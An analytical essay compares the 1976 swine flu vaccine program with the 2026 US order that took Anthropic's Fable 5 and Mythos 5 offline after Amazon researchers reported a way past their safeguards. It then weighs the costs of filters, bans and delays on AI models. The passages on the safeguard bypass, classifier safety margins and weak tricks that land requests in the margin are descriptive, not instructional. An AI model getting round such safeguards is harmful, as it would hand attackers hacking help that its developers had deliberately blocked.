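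The director of the Center for Disease Control, David Sencer, recommended that the government buy vaccine for all 200 million Americans, at a cost of about $135 million. The 1968 pandemic had caused about 33,000 deaths and cost $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic had caused about 70,000 deaths and cost $7 billion. With a perfectly effective vaccine, the action threshold would have been about 3.5% for a repeat of 1968 and 1.9% for a repeat of 1957. Given what experts believed about new strains, it's easy to see why they thought the risk was above those thresholds.

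President Gerald Ford called in the country's leading flu and public health experts on March 24, and they voted unanimously to go ahead. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said later. Many of the scientists felt Ford had decided before they arrived.

Evidence against the program was already appearing. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. An American study on monkeys also suggested the disease was mild. According to Sencer, officials reconsidered the program three times, but they did not stop it until December. Results from six volunteers were weak grounds for canceling the defense against a possible repeat of 1918, but they were a good reason to look for ways to commit less to the program.

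By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was affecting one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The Center for Disease Control suspended vaccination, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

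The federal government had spent over $100 million on the program, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The total was therefore about two-thirds higher than Ford's original request, although only a fifth of the population had received the vaccine. Vaccinating everyone would have exposed five times as many people to side effects. Sencer had compared the $135 million request with the cost of past pandemics without considering that the vaccine itself might hurt people.

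A member of the official vaccine committee had proposed a more limited plan: make the vaccine, but store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. He thought they should be careful about injecting foreign material into nearly 200 million people. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. Some experts say that Sencer and a few members talked it over during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 doctors had administered only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

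Stockpiling would not have saved the cost of the vaccine, but it would have avoided the injuries and the lawsuits. Because an injection can't be undone, storing the vaccine unless the flu returned would also have kept most of the benefit of waiting until more was known. Whether stockpiling was the better choice depends on how quickly vaccinators could have reached people once the flu returned, and the committee should have tried to find that out.

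Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight, and this seems fair for the decision to make the vaccine. They mainly criticize the people in charge for not listening to dissent. They also credit the program with some lasting benefits, including a national system of disease surveillance and better knowledge of vaccine side effects.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

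AI has no equivalent of a flu season to show whether a precaution was needed, and it is not yet known whether the restrictions of June 2026 were necessary. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organizations on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. By Friday night, nobody outside the company could use either version.

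*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 organizations to use an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company promptly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

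That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the problem but added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern.

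On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed shortly after 5 p.m. It required a government license before any foreign national, including even Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

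#### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the letter's two legal grounds was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it calls a license requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

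An unnamed official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a person familiar with the matter gave another reason for the order, saying the White House suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group it was or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

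The administration also distinguished these models from others on the market, which an official said did not pose the same risk because they were less capable, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Any later model that reached the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. So the order restricted models partly on the basis of capability, although nobody had published the level at which the restriction would apply.

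#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that in a demonstration it reviewed, the model identified a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that before the launch it had worked with the US and British governments and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that none had found a universal way around them.

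After the episode ended, Anthropic published fuller results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the reported method gave access only to routine defensive work, which its filters had been blocking as an extra margin of safety.

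#### Did the company refuse to act?

The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's opening position was that this was not a real issue and that it would do nothing.

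A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Another person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it was given a 90-minute deadline after no earlier sign of a national security concern. Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Both sides agree that Amodei argued on Friday that the flaw was narrow. If someone in the government believed that the flaw was dangerous and that Anthropic would not fix it, forcing a resolution was reasonable. But the company may have declined to treat the flaw as an emergency because it was not one.

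#### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. They later resumed with several agencies, including the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On June 26 Lutnick allowed a set of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using it.

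Anthropic meanwhile trained a new safety classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

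It is not clear which of these things led the government to lift the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* made the same point at the time, and neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic immediately answered the outlet's questions.

### Was it a false alarm?

The case meets the first half of Hansen and Tickner's definition because the government restricted the models over a suspected danger. The second half requires strong evidence that the danger did not exist. Whether there is such evidence depends on exactly what officials suspected, which they have never explained publicly.

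The public evidence suggests that Amazon's method gave hackers nothing new, though the officials behind the order may have thought it did. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its own tests, but it named eight models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check. If the Commerce Department's testers did judge the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, that also counts against the alarm, since they work for the department that issued the order.

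A more serious worry is that the flaw might have been a sign of worse ones. On June 12 nobody could be sure how much further an attacker might get by building on it, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way around any model's safeguards. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, so it can't show what a skilled attacker would have obtained from Fable 5 after another month of trying. No one had found a general bypass by June 30, but the model had been offline for most of that time.

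Public information gives no basis for judging the suspicion about China. A better filter on Fable 5 would have done little against an intruder in Mythos, so either the government had dropped this worry by the end of June or it relied on Anthropic's other promises.

Under the definition, the claim that the reported flaw gave attackers a dangerous new ability looks like a false alarm, but there is not enough evidence to say whether the order as a whole was one.

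The new classifier makes it harder to judge later whether the order was necessary, because supporters of the order can now attribute any absence of attacks to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests then go to a weaker model. If the alarm was false, it was still affecting users after the models came back.

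Better evidence probably exists. The government could publish the National Security Agency's check of Amazon's findings, the Commerce Department's test results, and whatever it can safely disclose about Chinese access. Amazon could let independent researchers repeat its work. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attacks on the safeguards, so in June it could have searched for anyone who had used the method before the shutdown. Its account of the episode includes no result from such a search. A search that found no one would cover only about three days of public use, but it would be more informative than the comparison with other models because it would concern real attackers.

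Whether the order was a good decision is a separate question. The critics' best argument, made in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, is that the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for calling a model too dangerous. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because every model's safeguards have some narrow weakness. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

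The size of the restriction is easier to criticize. Officials could have left the model up and asked Anthropic to block the reported method within days. They say they did ask for a fix and the company refused, so much of the case for the order depends on a disputed phone call.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. No one had reported a flaw this time. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the government wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

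OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to a small group of customers. It proposed names, and the government gave feedback on them. The company did not want such vetting to become the long-term default (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). It also said that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, fell short of the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety rules. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced one that worked.

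The Commerce Department's testers examined the model further, and OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced a full release, which followed on July 9, thirteen days after the limited one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cites a source who described this as a green light from the government. A White House official objected that companies need no such permission and decide for themselves when to release a model.

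The request to OpenAI is better treated as a restriction, because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier and OpenAI could hardly have ignored that. If the official is right, Hansen and Tickner would not count the episode, because no regulator restricted anything. Excluding it would be strange, since customers had to wait for a model that OpenAI had planned to open to everyone at once.

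Even then, the delay is hard to call a false alarm. The government wanted time to find out whether GPT-5.6 was dangerous, and had not claimed that it was. A pause for testing can be worthwhile even if the tests find nothing, as a medical scan can be when it comes back clear. The delay was wasted only if the tests could not have changed the decision, or if the testers could have done them before the planned launch. The second is a real possibility because OpenAI had shown the government the model's abilities in advance.

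Evidence of what the testers found in those thirteen days is missing. They may have discovered weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed, or confirmed what the company had already reported. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished a framework for handling such models in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders don't know what result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market.

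## What is lost when a useful AI system is withheld or filtered?

When an AI system is restricted, customers lose the difference between that system and the best alternative, which is usually much smaller than the system's total value. A delay like the thirteen days before the full release of GPT-5.6 therefore does little harm to customers who already have something nearly as good, but a lot to those who don't. Researchers have measured such losses in a few cases, but most of the evidence comes from 2023, when AI systems were far weaker.

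### Counting forgone benefits

A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

forgone benefit = v × n × t

- v is how much more a user gains each week from the restricted system than from the next best one available.
- n is the number of users affected.
- t is the length of the delay in weeks.

Suppose a developer withholds a model from 10,000 biologists for ten weeks. The model would save each of them five hours a week, but an older model, still available, saves them three, so each loses two hours a week. Over the ten weeks they lose 200,000 hours in total, worth $12 million at $60 an hour. Ignoring the older model would overstate the loss as 500,000 hours, or $30 million.

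If the biologists finish their experiments a little later, people who use the results from then on gain as much as they would have, but patients who die in the meantime lose the benefit for good. Suppose the work leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year. Losing two hours of each 40-hour week during ten weeks of restriction delays the work by about half a week, so about ten people die who would otherwise have lived. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of roughly $100 million, eight times the value of the lost hours.

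Adding the two figures would be wrong, because the hours are valuable mainly for what the biologists discover in them. The second figure is also much less certain, because it assumes that the work succeeds, that nobody else would have found the treatment sooner, and that the half-week delay isn't made up during a slow clinical trial. If the chance that all three hold is only 10%, the expected loss is one life.

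The formula treats v as constant, but v usually changes during a delay. It shrinks when a competitor releases an equally good system. It starts out higher if people already use the system, because switching takes work.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority found that it violated privacy law. Access returned on April 28. The authority was worried about personal data, not ChatGPT's abilities, so this was not a precautionary restriction. But the ban came without warning and applied to only one country, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. The results are dated, since ChatGPT was four months old at the time.

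Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a finished version of their software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half its usual level. The drop lasted two business days, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly. Italians also searched Google more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time looking for ways around the ban.

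Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this one and reached a different result. It covered over 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output during the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners wrong answers that took a long time to fix, or it may have distracted them.

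Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, counting the projects users started and the code changes they made or proposed. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italians' output fell by 6.4%. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced users' output did not change significantly.

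Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's window was too short, but that can't fully explain the different results. They estimate that output was about 8% lower in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The studies used different comparison countries and measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a user had done anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. A small overall loss seems plausible, but the effect on beginners is unclear. Neither study shows how useful the missing code would have been.

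Workarounds make these results harder to interpret. Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, although many companies prohibit VPNs on work devices. Programmers could also pay for GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% on projects in languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages, a difference they considered too small to suggest that many programmers switched to Copilot. If people got around the ban, the studies understate how useful ChatGPT was, but they still measure the loss the ban caused, because people will try to get around any ban.

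Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers to Italy's ChatGPT ban. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared listed Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian firms whose work was most exposed to ChatGPT did about 9% worse on the stock market than less exposed firms. Small and new firms suffered most, and the exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after access returned. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, perhaps because the ban protected some large firms from smaller rivals.

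Lost work can't explain a 9% fall. If a firm's shares are worth twenty years of profits, losing a month's profit reduces their value by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared further bans or stricter rules, which is how the researchers explain the lack of a recovery. Alternatively, the comparison may have picked up some other difference between the firms. The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), omits the 9% figure and focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and the ban made forecasts less accurate.

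### Outages and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Outages provide a similar test on a smaller scale. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined American share trading while ChatGPT was down. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that the study found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, starting about half an hour into an outage. The drop was larger for companies with news that day, which suggests that investors had been using ChatGPT to digest the news. But less trading is not a loss in itself, and investors may have made some of the same trades later.

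The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better guide to current models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats it as a natural experiment and compares how often project owners accepted code from Fable 5's users before, during and after the suspension. The control group is developers who had never used the model. The strongest model still available to Fable 5's users, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. Yet according to the paper, the higher-scoring models did not get more work done. If that is right, v was close to zero for these developers, at least on this measure.

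The acceptance rate may miss much of what a better model offers, though, such as letting developers finish sooner or attempt harder projects. Developers also had Fable 5 for only three days before it disappeared, hardly enough time to change how they work.

Reports of large gains from an AI system often use the wrong comparison for measuring what is lost when that system is withheld. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a huge codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. For a customer who lost Fable 5 but could still use Opus 4.8, the loss depends on how long Opus 4.8 would have taken.

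Losing every model at once is presumably much worse than losing one. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of office workers who went four days without language models. It found that this left gaps in how they worked. Restricting a single model would leave such gaps only if nothing similar were available.

### The safety margin

A filter removes some of a model's value for certain users but leaves most of it intact. The loss depends partly on the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks on purpose.

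Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters are meant to block plainly dangerous requests, such as asking the model to chain together several ways of breaking into a system. They are also meant to block ambiguous requests, such as asking it to find security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. As a safety margin, the filters also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

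The margin protects against two kinds of failure. A classifier sometimes misclassifies a request, and a wide margin makes a small error less likely to let something dangerous through. Users also try to trick classifiers, and a weak trick may only get them into the margin, where the answers are mostly harmless. Anthropic thinks this happened with the method that Amazon reported in June.

The action threshold, the chance of danger above which a filter should step in, helps explain why a developer would accept so many false alarms. Suppose sending a harmless request to a weaker model costs the user $1, while answering a dangerous one would do $100,000 of damage on average. If diverting dangerous requests prevents all of that damage, the filter should divert any request with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold will be harmless.

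Anthropic's June and August posts about Fable 5 count blocked requests inside the margin as false positives, but the system card for Fable 5.1 does not. Under the system card's definition, a company could widen its margin, block many more harmless requests and report no increase in false positives.

### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. The company's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and harmful and beneficial biology can look much the same. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about such toxins would also block that kind of research.

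Biologists can lose almost all use of a system even when the overall fallback rate is below 5% of sessions. If they account for 3% of sessions and trigger the filter every time, while everyone else triggers it in 1% of sessions, the overall rate is only about 4%.

Biologists could have lost a lot of useful help to the filters. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model without some of the filters. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The second result is more useful for estimating v, because blocked requests went to an Opus model, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred ideas were.

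Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the filter was so broad. Making it more precise before release would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the broad filter was clearly better for users, because biologists would have had to wait either way and everyone else got the model sooner.

Critics could reasonably ask for a comparison with a narrower filter at launch, which would have let more biologists use the model but might also have let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says that a precise filter takes time to build. It rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The new version came out on August 7, about two months after the launch. A developer already selling a model to most of its customers may feel less pressure to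 hurry with the rest, but a two-month wait does not suggest neglect.

In Anthropic's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people understand symptoms or lab results, and clinicians can use it for more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic wants to give vetted researchers in these fields separate access.

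Cutting fallbacks by 85% can reduce the total loss to users by much less than 85%, because some fallbacks cost users more than others. Suppose 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks are eliminated, and each had cost users $1 because the weaker model could explain a blood test almost as well. If the remaining 150 cost $50 each, the total loss falls from $8,350 to $7,500, or by only about 10%. The true values are unknown, but the requests that are still blocked probably include many of the most valuable ones.

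### Is a filter worth the uses it blocks?

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh the misuse that a restriction prevents against the legitimate use it obstructs. They multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

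The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefits lost, so a filter does more good than harm if the product is above 1. One passage in the paper defines the second ratio upside down, which would give a better-aimed filter a lower score, but the formula uses the correct ratio.

Suppose a model receives a million legitimate biology requests worth $5 each and 20 requests from would-be poisoners, each of which would cause $1 million of harm on average. The Value Ratio, total potential harm divided by total legitimate value, is then $20 million / $5 million, or 4. When the filter catches a request, a weaker model answers it instead. This removes 40% of the value if the request is legitimate and 50% of the harm if it is a misuse.

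| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses caught | 99% | 90% |
| Legitimate uses caught | 95% | 15% |
| Harm prevented | $9.9 million | $9.0 million |
| Benefits lost | $1.9 million | $0.3 million |
| Harm prevented ÷ benefits lost | 5.2 | 30 |
| Net gain | $8.0 million | $8.7 million |
| Net gain if each misuse would cause $5 million of harm | $47.6 million | $44.7 million |

Both filters are well worth having, and the narrow one is better. But if each misuse would cause $5 million of harm, the broad filter is better, even though its ratio is still much lower (26 against 150). The ratio can therefore show whether a filter is better than nothing, but it is a poor way to choose between filters. To choose between them, a developer has to compare the extra harm the broader filter prevents with the extra benefits it destroys.

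The ratio also leaves out the cost of building the filter, and the number of would-be poisoners is as hard to estimate as any of the probabilities in the action threshold. Anderljung and Hazell recognize that restrictions on what a model can do are often imprecise, because its developer rarely knows why someone is asking. A question about how best to hack a network could come from a criminal or from someone who protects it. They therefore favor such restrictions mainly where the harm would be large, later defenses would not be enough, and the restriction can be targeted precisely.

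### Defenders and safety researchers lose too

A restriction can obstruct people who are working to reduce the danger that prompted it. Three days after the government forced Fable 5 offline, about 100 cybersecurity professionals published an open letter calling for its return. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Defenders use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. If an attacker finds a flaw first, fixing it later may not undo the damage, so delaying defenders can cause permanent harm.

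Attackers lost Fable 5 too, so the order weakened defense only if defenders had been benefiting from the model more than attackers had. That seems likely if its filters worked, since they blocked attacks more thoroughly than repairs. But the filters also blocked many requests to find flaws, so defenders had less to lose. The signatories included the chief executives of two security companies, who know security work well but may have had a business interest in getting the model back.

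Anderljung and Hazell describe how defenders could eventually win. If it is possible to write code without flaws, a defender who finds and repairs every flaw leaves attackers with nothing to exploit. Slowing defenders down would then prolong the period in which attacks are possible, even if it slowed attackers equally.

Anderljung and Hazell warn that cutting academics off from the most advanced AI models could seriously weaken society's ability to understand the models' limits and effects. Losing that access could also make a false alarm last longer, because outsiders who might have shown that a model was harmless would be unable to test it.

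### Estimates for whole economies

Estimates of what AI regulation costs a whole economy are much larger but rest on much weaker evidence. Joshua Levine argues in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) that legislators should count the products and discoveries their rules prevent. He wrote the paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulation. He cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world economic output by 2–10% within a few years. He also compares the United States with the European Union, which he says regulates technology on the precautionary principle. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 American startups attracted 165% more venture capital than those in the EU.

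The forecasts describe what AI as a whole might add, but Levine doesn't estimate how much of that any law would take away, or give legislators a way to estimate it. If AI would add 5% to a state's yearly output, a law that delays a tenth of that gain by a year would cost the state 0.5% of a year's output, while a law that delays a thousandth of it would cost 0.005%.

Regulation may well have widened the gap between the US and Europe, but comparing the two can't show by how much. The US also has a larger pool of investors and a huge market that mostly shares one language. Several of its biggest technology firms were already dominant before the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, and long before its AI Act. Levine's paper also covers many kinds of state and local laws, including rules on deepfakes, so even a good estimate of their cost would be little help in estimating what is lost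 when one powerful model is filtered or delayed.

His basic point is still sound. A company that a rule prevents from starting has no customers to complain about losing it, so legislators who listen only to existing firms will underestimate the harm the rule does.

### Who loses most, and why it is hard to see

The people who lose most are those who benefit a lot from a system and have no good substitute, and they are not always the weakest. Small firms appear to have suffered most from Italy's ban, but Chong reports that trading during the ChatGPT outages fell more among large professional investors than among ordinary ones. Fable 5's biology filter probably harmed professional researchers most, along with patients who have never used the model, if it delays a treatment.

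Doctors could count the people whom the 1976 flu vaccine had apparently injured, but nobody can list the patients who would have recovered if a filter had not kept a biologist from getting a better answer in June 2026. Those patients will never be able to trace their illness to the filter either. Officials may have to face the victims of a dangerous model they let through, but they will almost never have to face the people harmed when they block a harmless one, and this probably makes them more cautious than the harms justify.

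Even users see only part of the loss. Fable 5 users are notified when a weaker model has taken over, but they can't see what the stronger one would have answered. Some may stop asking, and *RAW* (2026) proposes a way to measure this by comparing what users do after a model refuses a request with what they do after it answers the same request in another conversation. In one example, ten conversations contained an identical prompt, and the model refused nine times and complied once. Across many such cases, the comparison shows whether refusals drive people away, but not what those people would have achieved with an answer.

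A developer could estimate v by privately running a sample of harmless blocked requests through both models and asking experts to compare the answers. The estimate would be fair for the people who made those requests, but it would miss the biologists who had already stopped using the model.

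## Does restricting AI hand an advantage to competitors?

A biologist who gives up on a filtered model may move to another company's, and a government that loses access to an American model may look for a Chinese or European one. Opponents of precautionary restrictions often make this their main objection, arguing that the danger remains because someone else supplies the same ability, while the careful company or country falls behind. Whether they are right depends mostly on how good the substitutes are.

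### Where the customers and the attackers go

Suppose a company that earns $100 million a month withholds its newest model for a month and offers customers an older one instead. If a rival sells something as good as the new model, perhaps 40% of the customers leave and half of those never return. The company then loses $40 million in the month of the restriction and $20 million in each of the next eleven, or $260 million over the year. The customers lose very little, and the rival gains most of what the company loses. If nobody else sells anything comparable, nearly all the customers wait. The company keeps its lead, but its customers go without the better model for a month.

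Would-be attackers can also switch to a rival's model. If nine in ten of them could do the same damage with it, a restriction prevents only a tenth of the loss. The danger would then have to be ten times as likely to justify the restriction as it would if no attacker could switch.

Customers and attackers want different things from a model, so one group may have a good substitute when the other does not.

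| What rivals' models can do | Customers | Developer | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work and the dangerous task | Lose little | Loses business | Little |
| Ordinary work only | Lose little | Loses business | A lot |
| The dangerous task only | Lose a lot | Keeps most business | Little |
| Neither | Lose a lot | Keeps most business | A lot |

A restriction is hardest to justify when rivals' models can replace the restricted model for the dangerous task but not for ordinary work. This may have been partly true of the order against Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, researchers found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the latest American models at finding security bugs but lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at other tasks. Finding a bug is only the start of an attack, though,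 and Anthropic considered Fable 5's underlying model to be also better than any other at exploiting bugs. If Anthropic was right, attackers could substitute GLM-5.2 for only part of an attack.

For many customers, the nearest substitute for Fable 5 was another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept selling while Fable 5 was offline. GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Anyone who left Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.2 to save money therefore had a reason to switch even before the order.

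The effect on a country also depends on where the new supplier is. The United States loses ground if customers switch to foreign suppliers or if its companies develop new models more slowly, but not if a bank replaces Anthropic with OpenAI. A limit on release doesn't have to slow development, because the company can keep training models and using them internally. The June order might have slowed development if it had lasted, since it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

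### The careful developer who stops alone

Another reason for safety-minded developers not to stop alone is that less careful ones would carry on. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to halt training under certain conditions. Its previous policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

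Anthropic described a collective action problem in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept the passage almost word for word in a later version.

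The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard even if others don't. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, the recommended standard includes protection against the best-equipped governments, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. Some of its other commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

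Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy and blamed the change on competition, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of security for a model's parameters is not currently possible, and this would be a problem even for a company with no rivals.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. It restricted the model anyway, and because it was unsure, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. Other developers that restrict a model on suspicion will probably also lack the evidence to persuade their rivals, so they are most likely to act alone when the restriction is most likely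 to be a false alarm.

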